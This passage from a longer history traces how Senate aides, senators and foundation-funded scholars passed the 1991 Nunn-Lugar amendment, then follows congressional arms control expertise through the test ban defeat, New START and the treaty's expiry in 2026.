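Attaching the proposal to a must-pass bill did not protect it. The foreign relations committees objected that foreign aid was their responsibility. Then, on November 5, Harris Wofford, a Democrat, unexpectedly won a Senate election in Pennsylvania against Bush's former attorney general after campaigning to put domestic needs first. Many legislators took this as a warning against spending abroad. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Next Steps in U.S. Nonproliferation Policy*, politicians were asking why the country should help a former enemy when it had pressing needs at home. Two days after the election, Senator James Exon spoke of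 a "new firestorm" over the plan. The White House did nothing to defend it, and on November 13 Nunn and Aspin gave up.

### What the foundations had paid for

The analysis that revived the plan came from a network nearly ten years old. David Hamburg, a doctor, became president of the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a grant-making foundation, in 1982. A year later the foundation began a programme called Avoiding Nuclear War, which paid for research on arms control, contacts between American and Soviet scholars, and meetings between specialists and legislators.

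Two other foundations shared the work. The MacArthur Foundation made seven grants to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, between 1984 and 1989. The last was worth $5 million over five years. The W. Alton Jones Foundation joined Carnegie in paying for a series of Washington dinners on security policy, and all three foundations supported a group of American and Soviet scientists who advised Gorbachev on disarmament. Carnegie and MacArthur also helped fund Aspen Institute seminars for legislators. Nunn was at an Aspen conference when he received the invitation to Moscow, which may not have been a coincidence.

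Three recipients of these grants were John Steinbruner at Brookings, William Perry at Stanford and Ashton Carter at Harvard. Perry had been a senior Pentagon official under President Jimmy Carter. They developed an idea they called cooperative security, in which the United States and the Soviet Union would open their arsenals to each other's inspection and reduce them together. Before 1991 this was mainly a proposal for two stable governments, but Ashton Carter's team then applied it to a Soviet Union that was falling apart.

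*Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a Harvard study published in November 1991, explained how the Soviet government controlled its nuclear weapons and how that control could fail if republics seceded or public order broke down. It recommended that the United States set up a programme to assist whatever states emerged. Ashton Carter later said that his team had the study but did not yet have an audience among people in power.

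The foundations had also given him a way to reach such people. He and Perry had often met Nunn and Lugar at Carnegie's meetings, so the senators already knew the men who came to brief them. Kingdon calls this sort of patient work "softening up", and in this case professors did it and a foundation paid for most of it.

### From briefing to vote, November 19 to 25

On November 19, Hamburg brought Ashton Carter, Perry and Steinbruner to see Nunn and Richard Lugar, a Republican from Indiana. Ashton Carter presented the Harvard findings. In a memoir quoted by Soskis, he and Perry recalled finding that the senators and three of their aides, Robert Bell, Kenneth Myers Jr. and Richard Combs, "were working on a similar scheme for joint action". When the others left, Ashton Carter stayed with the three aides and they began drafting.

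On Thursday Nunn and Lugar hosted a breakfast for 16 senators from both parties. Ashton Carter repeated the briefing and stayed while the senators bargained over their support, which Nunn made him promise not to reveal. The group settled on $500 million for the weapons and a separate $200 million to transport humanitarian aid. Nunn and Lugar argued for the plan in the *Washington Post* the next day.

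They also needed a bill to attach it to, because Congress was about to adjourn for the year. They chose one connected with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery and similar equipment. The bill would let the president give surplus American equipment to NATO allies. Otherwise, the United States would have to destroy about 2,000 tanks at its own expense. The administration had asked for the bill, and hardly anyone opposed it. Joseph Biden of the Foreign Relations Committee was managing it on the floor, which helped address the complaint that Nunn's committee was intruding on another committee's jurisdiction. On Saturday the Senate agreed to consider only a short list of amendments to the bill, including the Nunn-Lugar proposal, which came to a vote on Monday.

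In their memoir, Ashton Carter and Perry misdated the vote to November 28, which was Thanksgiving Day, and wrongly wrote that the Senate attached the amendment to the annual defense bill. The Congressional Record's *Senate Debate on the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act* (1991) gives the correct date and bill. Graham Allison, their Harvard colleague, made a similar mistake about the bill in an account quoted by Russia Matters. The two sponsors and the two professors also disagree about whose office the briefing took place in. These discrepancies don't change the story much, but the account of who drafted the law depends mainly on the memoir, and one of the two men who wrote it was in the room and had reason to be proud of the result.

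The amendment's text supports part of his account. It opens with findings, the clauses in which Congress states why it is acting. These list three dangers: that the weapons might be divided unsafely among new states, that someone might seize, steal, sell or use them, and that weapons or know-how might leave Soviet territory. The main conclusion of the Harvard study, which Nunn read out during the debate, lists the same three dangers in almost the same words. Soskis had left open how much of the study went into the law. The study's statement of the problem clearly did, but the rules on funding and the conditions for receiving it owed more to the Senate's own concerns.

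### The aides' earlier careers

Combs was a career diplomat who had learned about the Soviet government in Moscow rather than in the Senate. He was second in charge of the American embassy there in October 1986, when Soviet authorities forced the mission to cut about 200 employees (Eckel 2017, *We'll Make This Thing Run Ourselves And To Hell With The Russians*). He had therefore been on Nunn's staff for at most five years when he helped write the amendment.

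Doug George, another arms control specialist, had reached Nunn's committee by a similar route. He joined it about a year before his death in September 1991, after a long career in intelligence. In *Doug George*, Nunn (1991) told the Senate that the committee had known it was getting a "seasoned professional". Nunn's committee could recruit people who had spent decades on the subject elsewhere, whereas Weiss had learned it on the job.

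Much less is on record about the other two drafters, Nunn's aide Bell and Lugar's aide Myers. Published accounts of the drafting don't say how long either had worked on arms control. Kenneth Myers III, who joined Lugar's staff in 1995 and later ran the Pentagon agency responsible for the programme, is a different person. The National Security Archive's *Full program of Nunn Lugar 25 celebration* (2021) also credits Marty Morris, Lugar's chief of staff for 23 years, but Morris retired in 2013, so nearly all of that service came after the vote.

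The senators had been in Congress longer than their aides. Nunn had served since 1973 and chaired Armed Services since 1987, while Lugar had served since 1977 and chaired Foreign Relations in the mid-1980s. This case is therefore weaker evidence than Weiss's or Rydell's that an aide should spend decades in Congress. Decades of accumulated knowledge did matter, but it came from a diplomat, several professors and the two senators, and the aides had to put it into legal form quickly.

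### Six conditions and the words "committed to"

The amendment did not let the president help just any Soviet republic. The president first had to certify to Congress that the recipient was "committed to" six things:

1. spending a substantial amount of its own resources on destroying the weapons;
2. giving up military modernisation beyond its legitimate defense needs, and not replacing the weapons it destroyed;
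3. not reusing material from dismantled warheads in new ones;
4. helping the United States verify the destruction;
5. complying with all relevant arms control agreements;
6. respecting human rights, including the rights of minorities.

Nunn told the Senate that he had consulted colleagues in both parties on the text, and Lugar credited the work of some 20 senators. They settled on wording that had the president judge whether a recipient intended to meet each condition; a stricter version would have had the president certify that it already did. Jesse Helms of North Carolina, the most senior Republican on Foreign Relations and a determined opponent of foreign aid, suggested the condition on verification and put his name to the amendment, but he was absent for the vote.

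Malcolm Wallop, a Republican from Wyoming, questioned the conditions at length on the floor. He asked who would decide what "substantial" meant, and Lugar answered that the president would. Wallop's main objection was that if Americans paid to destroy old Soviet missiles, Moscow would have more money to spend on new ones. Nunn conceded that the Soviet Union was still modernising its nuclear forces, but expected production to fall sharply by spring because the republics were cutting off the money.

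Wallop, who opposed the amendment, also found a drafting fault in the text, which the aides had written quickly. The second condition could be read as allowing a recipient to replace destroyed weapons if it had a legitimate defense need. Nunn rewrote the clause on the spot.

The fifth condition shows why the stricter wording could have blocked the programme. Wallop cited a presidential report from February 1991 that found the Soviet Union in violation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the convention banning biological weapons. No president could have certified full compliance after that report. When Wallop asked whether the sponsors meant full compliance, Nunn replied that the key words were "committed to" and that the president would judge. The looser phrase also suited republics that were not yet independent, such as Ukraine, which could commit itself to treaties it had not had a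 chance to sign.

Some cosponsors described the amendment as stricter than it was. Senator Connie Mack said the president would have to certify that the Soviets "have met these obligations", and Senator John Chafee said aid could go only to a Soviet government that was complying with arms control agreements. They may have misread the text, but its wording let cautious senators present the conditions as strict while leaving the president room to act.

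Biden would have dropped the conditions altogether. He compared insisting on them to refusing to help unload a gun pointed at one's own head because its owner had broken some other promise. Paine and Cochran thought even the agreed wording might cause trouble. They doubted the president could learn enough to certify the conditions on verification and reuse unless the United States accepted similar inspections of its own warheads, which the administration was avoiding.

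### How the sponsors found the money

The sponsors still needed an appropriation and had only days to get one. Robert Byrd of West Virginia, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, had heard the morning's debate while presiding over the Senate. He had usually voted against foreign aid, but he told colleagues that the debate had persuaded him. Nunn had already changed the text at Byrd's request so that spending would depend on an appropriation.

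Byrd then offered his own amendment to urge the negotiators on an emergency spending bill, the last one still open that year, to include the money. He warned that otherwise the Senate might adopt the plan and see nothing happen for two months. Nunn and Lugar sent him a formal request the same day.

The Senate passed Byrd's addition and then the whole amendment. All eight senators who voted against it were Republicans, including Larry Pressler, whose name was on the Pakistan sanctions law. Wofford, whose election had frightened many of his new colleagues, voted for it. The next day House and Senate negotiators cut the $500 million to $400 million and the airlift money from $200 million to $100 million. Aspin gathered support in the House, which passed the measure by voice vote. Bush signed it on December 12, two weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved.

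### Why the Senate changed its mind

Neither the coup nor Nunn's reputation can explain the reversal by itself. The coup had taken place nearly three months before Nunn-Aspin failed, and Nunn had been unable to save that plan. Soskis suggests treating its failure as a kind of scientific control, with the Harvard briefing as the main change afterwards, but several other things changed in the same twelve days.

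Lugar's support gave the plan a Republican sponsor. The new text was also much narrower. Mack told the Senate that he could support it because the sponsors had removed humanitarian aid and the retraining of Soviet soldiers and workers. Byrd and others stressed that they did not regard the rest as foreign aid. The sponsors moved food and medicine into the separate airlift amendment, so senators could vote to destroy warheads without also voting for food aid. These were largely drafting changes, and drafting is where the aides are most likely to have made a difference.

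News from the Soviet Union was getting worse too. Five days before the vote, the Soviet defense ministry warned that it would use force to protect its bases from attacks by pro-independence groups. Ukraine was about to vote on independence. David Boren, chairman of the Intelligence Committee, said that American agencies were giving his committee serious warnings about the Soviet Union's stability.

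Soviet visitors had made the danger vivid. Senator Ted Stevens, a Republican, said that the delegation from the weapons ministry had made "a very, very compelling case". Sara Kutchesfahani, who wrote a doctoral dissertation on the episode, concluded that Soviet officials did more than anyone to convey a sense of crisis, and that the American experts gave the senators evidence to support their arguments. Paine and Cochran also emphasised the Soviet lobbying and did not mention the Harvard briefing. They had sponsored the rival talks, and each group of experts tended to remember the meetings it had arranged.

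Nunn and Lugar gave the briefing a good deal of credit. They wrote that once their colleagues knew Ashton Carter's analysis, hostility to aid for the Soviet Union seemed minor beside the danger, and that they had never seen Senate opinion change so abruptly. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (2012), an organisation Nunn co-founded, also says that the substance persuaded senators who disliked the politics.

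The politics had also improved, because a large majority protected everyone from criticism. Bob Dole, the Republican leader, complained that Democrats had been attacking Bush for helping foreigners, and said it would be unfair to criticise him for spending money that the Senate had approved by such a wide margin. Al Gore, a Democrat, agreed. The administration took no public position before the vote. Nunn said afterwards that the Senate had acted with "a very inactive and inert White House".

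Assessing the foundations' role, Soskis judged that Nunn might have passed something similar without the Harvard study, but almost certainly not as fast. That seems right. Nunn had wanted such a programme since August, and his aides were already working on one when Ashton Carter arrived. A former staff member at the Harvard centre told Kutchesfahani that Congress might have lacked content for its law without the study, and that the scholars needed the senators to turn their ideas into law.

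It is harder to say how much the speed mattered. Nunn told Byrd that he did not know whether Congress could do the same in February or March. But the programme spent its money slowly at first, so passing the law three months later might have delayed the work on the ground by less than that. The early offer may still have helped by showing the new governments that American money was available while they were deciding what to do with their weapons.

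### An unpopular cause in the middle of a crisis

In the autumn of 1991, the collapse of the Soviet Union led the news and senators talked about it constantly, but the sponsors lacked public support for spending money on it. In Kingdon's terms, the problem was obvious and a proposal was available, but the national mood opposed the spending.

The remedy also drew less interest than the crisis. Exon remarked during the debate that few senators were on the floor and even fewer reporters were in the press gallery. The lack of attention may have helped, because the sponsors had to convince colleagues over breakfast in a private room without first having to win over the public.

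Carnegie's longer history is more relevant to quiet periods. It began its programme in 1983, when fear of nuclear war was widespread, and kept funding it as relations with Moscow improved and the fear faded. The people it supported were therefore still studying Soviet weapons when the Soviet government began to fail. Foundations can sustain this kind of work more easily than a congressional office, which answers to voters every few years and may lose its staff after an election.

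### From transfer authority to a budget line

Congress provided the $400 million as transfer authority, which let the Pentagon use money it had already received for other purposes. Officials had to take the money from operations and maintenance accounts or working capital funds, and could not take anything essential to military readiness. They also had to notify Congress 15 days before committing any of it and report every quarter. The plan had been easier to pass because it added nothing to the budget, but all the money had to come from accounts that others in the Pentagon wanted to keep.

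Harahan wrote that the programme began slowly, as officers and officials in the new states worked out what they had inherited and whether to trust the offer. Hamburg travelled with Nunn and Lugar on their first assessment visit in 1992. The senators often returned in later years to inspect missile bases, storage depots and the sites where contractors cut up submarines.

The Clinton administration took office in January 1993 and put several of the plan's originators in charge of it. Aspin became secretary of defense, with Perry as his deputy and later his successor. Ashton Carter became the assistant secretary responsible for the programme. The Department of Defense later gave an award to some of the early staff, including Laura Holgate, Carter's assistant at Harvard, for getting the programme started. The programme was named Cooperative Threat Reduction in 1993 and received its own line in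 the defense budget in fiscal 1994. Its managers no longer had to take money from other accounts, although Congress still had to approve the sum each year.

The programme then began paying for some of what the sponsors had cut from the Nunn-Aspin plan in November 1991, including defense conversion and housing for former Soviet officers. Early on, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained about this spending and said the programme had done little to destroy nuclear weapons. Supporters could reply that homeless officers and factories without orders were part of the danger, but they had avoided that argument when they needed votes.

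The results took years. In a foreword to Harahan's history, Lugar and Nunn counted more than 7,600 strategic warheads deactivated by 2014, along with more than 2,500 missiles, 1,187 missile launchers, 155 bombers and 33 submarines destroyed. The deactivated warheads were not necessarily destroyed. In many cases, contractors separated them from their missiles and moved them to guarded sites in Russia. American money was also not solely responsible for these cuts, because arms control treaties already required many of them.

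Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had given up the nuclear weapons on their territory by 1996. They had their own reasons, but the programme paid for much of the work and gave American negotiators something to offer. That result has lasted, although cooperation with Russia later came to what the Stimson Center called a "quiet, unceremonious end".

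## 1994 to 2026: arms control after the Cold War and the loss of specialists

Nunn and Lugar had been studying Soviet weapons with other senators for six years before their amendment passed. Along with Stevens, Gore and Wallop, they were original members of the Arms Control Observer Group, which the Senate set up in 1985 to follow negotiations with Moscow. Most of the group's members left the Senate over the next two decades, and after the Cold War new senators had less reason to learn the subject. A few specialist aides stayed much longer. They helped keep programmes funded and win votes on treaties, but in 2026 the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired.

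### The Arms Control Observer Group

Between 1974 and 1979, presidents signed three nuclear treaties with the Soviet Union that the Senate had still not approved by 1985. Byrd, who then led the Senate's Democrats, thought the process was partly to blame. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Evolution of the Senate Arms Control Observer Group*, he complained that the Foreign Relations Committee became expert on each treaty while most other senators began to learn about it only after the negotiators had finished. He and Dole, the Republican leader, created a group of twelve senators from both parties, with Reagan's support.

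Members could join American delegations as observers, question the negotiators in confidence and talk informally with the Soviet side. The group held regular closed briefings for senators and their aides, and some aides could read classified papers on the talks. An aide who attended for several years could learn why the negotiators had settled on a clause long before senators voted on it.

In 1988 the Senate approved the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles, by 93 votes to 5. Four years later it approved START, which cut long-range nuclear weapons, by 93 to 6. The group's contribution is hard to measure. Both parties wanted arms control in those years, as the Federation of American Scientists acknowledged, and with margins this wide the Senate would probably have approved both treaties without the group's help.

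In 1999 Trent Lott, the Republican leader, had the group renamed the National Security Working Group and added missile defense and export controls to its subjects. President George W. Bush sought few binding arms agreements, so the group had little to observe for most of the next decade. It revived in 2009, when a new treaty was under negotiation, but in 2013 Senator Rand Paul tried to cut its $700,000 in funding. The Senate rejected the cut by 53 votes to 44, according to *Strengthening Senate Oversight of Nuclear Security*, a commentary from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland. Lugar, the last of the group's original members in the Senate, had left office that January.

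### Edward Levine and the chemical weapons treaty

Edward Levine worked for the Senate through nearly all of this. A political scientist, he joined the Intelligence Committee's staff in 1976, just after the Senate created the committee, and moved to Foreign Relations in 1997. He retired in 2011 after 35 years of service (Kerry, *Tribute to Edward Levine*, 2011). Levine was one of the few aides who kept the same subject while working for both parties. On the Intelligence Committee he represented two Republicans in turn, Clifford Case and David Durenberger, and then two Democrats, Howard Metzenbaum and Chuck Robb.

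One of his jobs was to write or co-write the committee's assessments of whether American intelligence could tell if another country was breaking a treaty. The Nuclear Security Working Group's *Dr. Edward Levine* lists such assessments for the second SALT treaty, the intermediate-range missile treaty, the conventional forces treaty, the chemical weapons ban and several others. Most senators cannot judge satellite or seismic evidence, yet they have to decide whether the other side could cheat without being caught. Someone who had studied that question for several treaties could compare the answers.

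The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the production and possession of chemical weapons, came to a vote in 1997. President George H. W. Bush's administration had negotiated it, but Helms now chaired Foreign Relations and opposed it. Levine (2019) recalled in *Richard Lugar (1932–2019), A Special Kind of Conservative* that Lugar kept Helms from controlling the committee's report on the treaty. Lugar also agreed to take up five amendments that Helms wanted in the resolution of approval, then helped defeat all of them. Lott was reportedly furious and told Lugar he would never get another treaty through the Senate, though Levine thought this story might be apocryphal.

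Levine had a major staff role in the Senate's work on the convention, but in his essay he gives Lugar the credit. This seems right for the manoeuvres he described. A committee expert could supply the arguments against each amendment, but only a senior Republican could get around a Republican chairman.

### Keeping the Nunn-Lugar programme going

Lugar also had to find money for the Nunn-Lugar programme every year, which was hardest under George W. Bush. According to Levine, he asked powerful colleagues for a favour each time and then owed them one. He showed them photographs and souvenirs from the yearly inspection trips to the former Soviet Union that his aide Kenneth Myers III organised for him.

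Lugar's aides stayed with him unusually long. Kenneth Myers Jr., who had helped draft the 1991 amendment, was his chief committee aide for nearly 30 years. Andrew Semmel covered national security on his personal staff for nearly 15. The younger Myers served for 14, until President Barack Obama took office. Lugar's one request of Obama was to put Myers in charge of the programme. Long service probably mattered more in these years than in 1991, because the sponsors had to defend the same spending each year to colleagues focused on other issues.

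In June 1996 Nunn and Lugar extended the programme with Pete Domenici, a Republican from New Mexico. Nunn set out the three main aims of their amendment in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1997* (1996). It gave former Soviet states more help securing weapons and nuclear material where they were. It paid to equip and train customs officers, both there and in the United States, to catch smuggled material. It also had the Pentagon and the Department of Energy train American police and fire departments to deal with a nuclear, chemical or biological attack. A new White House coordinator would supervise the whole effort.

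Biden estimated that all this could add $235 million to spending in the next fiscal year. The existing programme had averaged $300 million a year. The sponsors made their case in the evening, after most senators had gone home, and had ten minutes for debate the next morning. The Senate then adopted the amendment to the defense authorization by 96 votes to 0. In 1991, the Nunn-Aspin plan had failed to pass as part of that year's authorization.

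Attention to nuclear weapons had faded since the Soviet collapse, but people were still worried about terrorism. In 1995 a Japanese cult had released poison gas in the Tokyo subway, injuring more than 5,500 people, and a truck bomb had destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City. The sponsors linked an old programme to this newer fear. They had also held hearings that year to build support, showing how badly equipped American cities were for such attacks, and they could cite studies from Harvard, the Monterey Institute and a commission chaired by a former head of the FBI and CIA.

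Some senators had objections despite the large majority. Strom Thurmond, who chaired Armed Services, pointed out that no money had been appropriated for the new work. Russell Feingold disliked a clause that let soldiers make arrests in some emergencies. Glenn made the most detailed criticism. He thought the amendment treated loose nuclear material as a Russian problem, and he cited General Accounting Office reports going back to 1982 that showed the United States could not keep track of nuclear material it had exported. He also noted that the government had offered rewards for information on nuclear smuggling since 1955 and, as far as the FBI knew, had never paid one. Rydell was still on Glenn's staff, and the speech relied on the kind of audit that Rydell and Weiss had used for years. But none of the senators who spoke named an aide who had worked on the amendment, so the amendment is weaker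 evidence about staff than Rydell's 1994 law.

### The defeat of the test ban in 1999

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty would prohibit all nuclear explosions. Kimball recounted in *Learning From the 1999 Vote on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* that the Soviet Union and the United States had tried to negotiate such a ban in 1958 and again in 1963, when they settled for a partial one. President Bill Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in 1997, and Helms held it in his committee for two years.

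The treaty's opponents used part of that time to organise. The Washington Examiner's *The Right Thing for Our Country* credits much of their success to James Schlesinger, a former secretary of defense who spoke at a lunch for Republican senators on September 21, 1999. Schlesinger later briefed senators in small groups, and when Susan Collins of Maine wavered, he spent half an hour alone with her. By the end of the month Helms, Lott and two other senators, Jon Kyl of Arizona and Paul Coverdell of Georgia, had counted 44 firm votes against the treaty, 10 more than they needed. Helms was then willing to release the treaty. Aides must have done much of this work, as Perle had for Jackson, but Lott said Schlesinger had influenced him more than anyone.

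The Senate needed unanimous consent to schedule the vote so quickly, so the Democrats had to agree to it. When they realised that they would lose, they tried to postpone it, but that needed unanimous consent too. Even John Warner, a Republican opponent of the treaty, wanted to avoid an outright rejection because of the message it would send abroad, according to International Information Programs' *Senate Moves Toward Rejection of Treaty* (1999), a government news report. According to an instalment of Kimball's article reprinted by Blog for Iowa (2009), Lott and the Democratic leader, Tom Daschle, were close to a deal on the eve of the vote when five Republicans, including Helms, Kyl and Coverdell, hurried to Lott's office to stop it.

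On October 13 the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48. With 99 senators voting, supporters needed 66 votes and fell 18 short. The Senate had not voted down a security treaty since the Treaty of Versailles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*.

Kimball, who later ran the Arms Control Association and favoured the treaty, blamed his own side's miscalculations, party divisions and the failure of many senators to study the issues. Lott said the vote had been about the substance. There was some truth in this, because Lugar, who had supported the chemical weapons treaty and several nuclear ones, also voted no. He was not ready to give up testing for good and had doubts about verification. Levine thought Democrats had misread Republicans like Lugar by assuming that a senator was either for arms control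 or against it.

Levine worked on this treaty too, but as an aide to the committee's minority Democrats, he could not schedule hearings or make Helms hold them. More or better Democratic staff work was very unlikely to have won 18 votes. But it might have given the Democrats an accurate count of Republican opinion in September, and they might have refused the vote. The treaty would then have stayed in committee instead of being rejected.

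### New START, 2010

Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed New START in Prague on April 8, 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and let each inspect the other's bases. The first START treaty had expired the previous December, ending its inspections.

Officials began briefing the National Security Working Group in 2009, during the negotiations. About half of the invited senators came, but Kyl, who spoke for the Republicans on the treaty, had no interest in building agreement. By one account in the Federation of American Scientists history, he went to the meetings to find weaknesses and expose them in front of his colleagues. Senate staff responded by opening the meetings to every member of Foreign Relations and Armed Services, and made sure that one of the two Democratic chairmen, John Kerry or Carl Levin, was always there to answer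 him.

The treaty went to the Senate in May. Levin said in the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010) that three committees held 20 hearings and four briefings on it. Kerry and Lugar deliberately called Republican witnesses, along with officers whom George W. Bush had promoted.

Any change to the text of the treaty would have needed Russia's agreement. Senators' concerns therefore went into the resolution of approval, which the Foreign Relations Committee drafted. The resolution, printed in the Congressional Record, has conditions, understandings and declarations. Conditions bind the president, understandings go to the other government with the ratification papers, and declarations state only what the Senate believes or expects. Among other things, the conditions required the president to:

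- certify every year that American monitoring, together with the treaty's inspections, was good enough to detect violations;
- report by January 31 each year on both countries' reductions and on Russian compliance;
- seek talks with Russia on tactical nuclear weapons within a year, and report annually until the two countries reached an agreement;
- explain within 60 days how to make up the difference if Congress provided less than planned for the nuclear weapons laboratories and factories.

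Lugar obtained changes to the resolution that addressed many of the sceptics' complaints. Johnny Isakson, a Georgia Republican who voted for the treaty, thanked both leaders of the committee for language on missile defense and on modernising the weapons complex. This is the clearest example in these years of what specialist staff can do in a treaty fight. They could find wording that gave a hesitant senator a reason to vote yes without giving Moscow grounds to reopen the negotiations. The wording also gave Congress information for as long as the treaty lasted.

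During the floor debate, the committee filled a room below the chamber with dozens of officials, who had briefing books and computer links to their departments. Kerry recalled that senators often asked Levine instead, because he knew the answer. Retirement speeches exaggerate, but senators did need quick answers. Republicans had submitted 38 amendments by December 19, according to *New START Debate (Day 8, the final day)*, a running account by two supporters of the treaty (Isaacs and Reif, 2010). The Senate defeated all six that would have changed the treaty's text. It accepted two additions to the resolution, one on missile defense and one from Kyl on speeding up funding for the weapons complex, but Kyl still voted against the treaty.

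On December 22, 2010, the Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26, with 13 Republicans in favour. If seven of them had voted no, the treaty would have failed.

Levine worked for the committee's Democrats on both the test ban and New START, so his expertise cannot explain why one failed and the other passed. In 1999 there were 45 Democratic senators, so the test ban's supporters needed at least 21 Republicans. New START's supporters needed only seven in 2010. Kerry, who wanted the treaty, held the committee chair that Helms had held in 1999, and he had seven months to persuade people. This time Lugar led the Republican supporters. New START was also a smaller commitment than a permanent end to testing, and the administration could offer doubtful senators money for the weapons complex. *Chairman Kerry's Closing Floor Statement On New START* lists every living former secretary of state and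 the leaders of the armed forces among the treaty's supporters. Levine had few of these advantages to work with in 1999. In 2010, a knowledgeable staff helped turn them into votes.

### What aides knew by 2017

Levine retired the following summer. In December 2012, *John Isaacs Quoted in Global Security Newswire on Future of Arms Control* (Oswald, 2012) reported that the Senate was about to lose much of its expertise on nuclear weapons. Lugar had lost his seat, Kyl was retiring, and Obama was expected to make Kerry secretary of state. Experts counted Kyl's departure as a loss even though he had fought both treaties. Few arms agreements had come before the Senate since the Cold War, so younger senators had had little chance to learn the subject.

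Five years later, the Arms Control Association and Partnership for a Secure America, a group that promotes cooperation between the parties on foreign policy, tried to find out how much congressional aides still knew. For their report, *Empowering Congress on Nuclear Security* (Brosnan, Semmel and colleagues, 2018), they interviewed 20 aides in person, received 107 replies to an online survey and discussed the findings with a group of ten. The second author, Andrew Semmel, had spent nearly 15 years with Lugar.

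Specialists use the term nuclear security to mean guarding nuclear material, and the buildings that hold it, against theft and sabotage, but most aides took it to mean security from any nuclear threat. When a survey asked what came to mind when someone in Congress raised it, 30 percent of respondents mentioned North Korea. Interviewers also spoke to 20 aides. The ten who dealt directly with the subject rated their knowledge of nuclear materials at 4.3 on average on a five-point scale, while the ten who handled foreign policy more generally rated theirs at 2.2. All 20 thought security around the world needed improvement, but they agreed little on how to improve it. When asked for an example of leadership by Congress, half named the Nunn-Lugar programme, which was by then 26 years old.

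The way offices divided work added to the confusion. An energy aide often knew about nuclear materials because of domestic power stations and waste, while a foreign policy aide dealt with security abroad. Only 11 percent of legislative aides covered both subjects.

Aides depended heavily on outside sources. In the interviews, 85 percent regularly used think tanks and other private organisations, and 40 percent used the Congressional Research Service. In the larger survey, 84 percent used the Research Service and 76 percent used private organisations. Only about a third of either group regularly turned to the executive branch, which runs the programmes. Aides found the agencies' liaison offices slow and worried that political appointees would slant the answers. Those who knew officials personally could get around the liaison offices, but such contacts take time to build, and half of the aides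 had worked in Congress for about four years or less.

Aides with longer service rated themselves as more familiar with the subject. This fits the idea that specialists learn on the job, but the finding comes from only 20 interviews, in which aides estimated their own knowledge. Survey respondents volunteered, so they were probably more interested in the subject than the average aide. Some may also have given interviews, so the two sets of figures cannot be added together. The two organisations behind the study wanted Congress to pay more attention to nuclear security and to spend more on training, and the results supported their case. The study was the first of its kind, so it shows that knowledge was thin in 2017 but not how much deeper it had been in 1991.

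From 2017 a fellowship programme placed nuclear specialists in congressional offices, three in the House at first and then five in the Senate. Weiss had also started as a congressional fellow. Whether any of the new fellows would stay for 23 years, as he did, depended on finding a member of Congress like Glenn to work for.

*Introducing the Newest Member of the Center Team* (Donlevy, 2026), an aide's account, suggests how the work had changed. Conor Donlevy began as a driver for Senator Sheldon Whitehouse and asked for any foreign policy task the office would trust him with. His first was a memo on a resolution supporting New START, into which he copied the contents of a fact sheet from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group. By the time the treaty expired, he was a junior aide to Senator Jeff Merkley, covering nuclear weapons "among other things" and still relying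 on the group's papers. That May he left to work for the group, whose board Levine had chaired since retiring. In this case the long experience was outside Congress, and a young aide drew on it. The arrangement costs little and works for facts, but an advocacy group cannot sit in on a classified briefing or negotiate a clause with the other party's staff.

### The end of cooperation with Russia

By 2012 Russian officials were indicating that they no longer needed American money to secure their weapons and did not want to reveal more about them. In June 2013 the two governments replaced the Nunn-Lugar agreement with a narrower one that left out the Russian defense ministry. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and that December it told the United States it was ending nearly all cooperation on the security of nuclear material inside Russia.

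In the same month, Congress withheld the $92.3 million that the administration had requested for such work in Russia in fiscal 2015. Brosnan and colleagues reported in 2018 that every defense authorization since then had prohibited the spending. Officials could waive the ban in an emergency, but none appeared to have done so.

More specialists in Congress could not have kept the programme going in Russia, because it depended on Russian officials granting access. Those specialists might have argued for a ban that was easier to lift, in case Moscow changed its mind. Where the decision belonged to Congress alone, committed members and their aides had some effect. The Obama administration proposed deep cuts to the Energy Department's nuclear security programmes in its second term, and Dianne Feinstein and Merkley got 26 senators from both parties to sign a letter opposing the cuts. Congress provided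 about $150 million more than the administration had asked for in fiscal 2013 and 2014, and another $200 million above the requests in 2017 and 2018. Even so, spending on the core programmes was lower in 2018 than in 2011.

### The expiry of New START

New START allowed for one extension of up to five years, which the US and Russian presidents used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), Russia proposed in September 2025 that both countries keep to the treaty's numerical limits after it expired, but Russian officials said President Donald Trump's administration showed little interest. The administration wanted talks that included China, which had declined to take part because its arsenal was much smaller. The treaty expired in early February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

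The executive branch was losing specialists as well. In July 2025 the State Department dismissed more than 1,300 employees in a reorganisation that merged its arms control and nonproliferation bureaus. That total does not show how many of them were arms control experts. Such experts conduct negotiations and write compliance reports, and Weiss had relied on people like them for information that political appointees would not give him.

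Most of the reporting requirements that Levine and his colleagues wrote into the 2010 resolution ended with the treaty. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Has Expired. Congress's Oversight Tools Shouldn't* lists what Congress lost. The president no longer has to certify each year that American monitoring is adequate, report on how the treaty is working, report on Russia's tactical weapons, or warn the Senate if Russia plans to exceed the limits. The list also includes briefings before and after meetings of the treaty's joint commission as a requirement, but the resolution put those in a declaration, so the Senate expected them without making them binding. The State Department used to publish unclassified versions of the reports, which were among the few regular official accounts of Russia's forces available to the public.

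NTI wants Congress to use the annual defense bill to fill the gap by requiring new reports if the United States decides to exceed the old New START limits. The reports would cover the likely Russian and Chinese responses, the cost of the increase and its effect on existing plans to modernise the arsenal, allies' views, and how the government intends to restrain Russian and Chinese forces. They would be useful before a build-up, but would not by themselves restore the yearly information on Russia, because they would be due only if the United States decided to expand.

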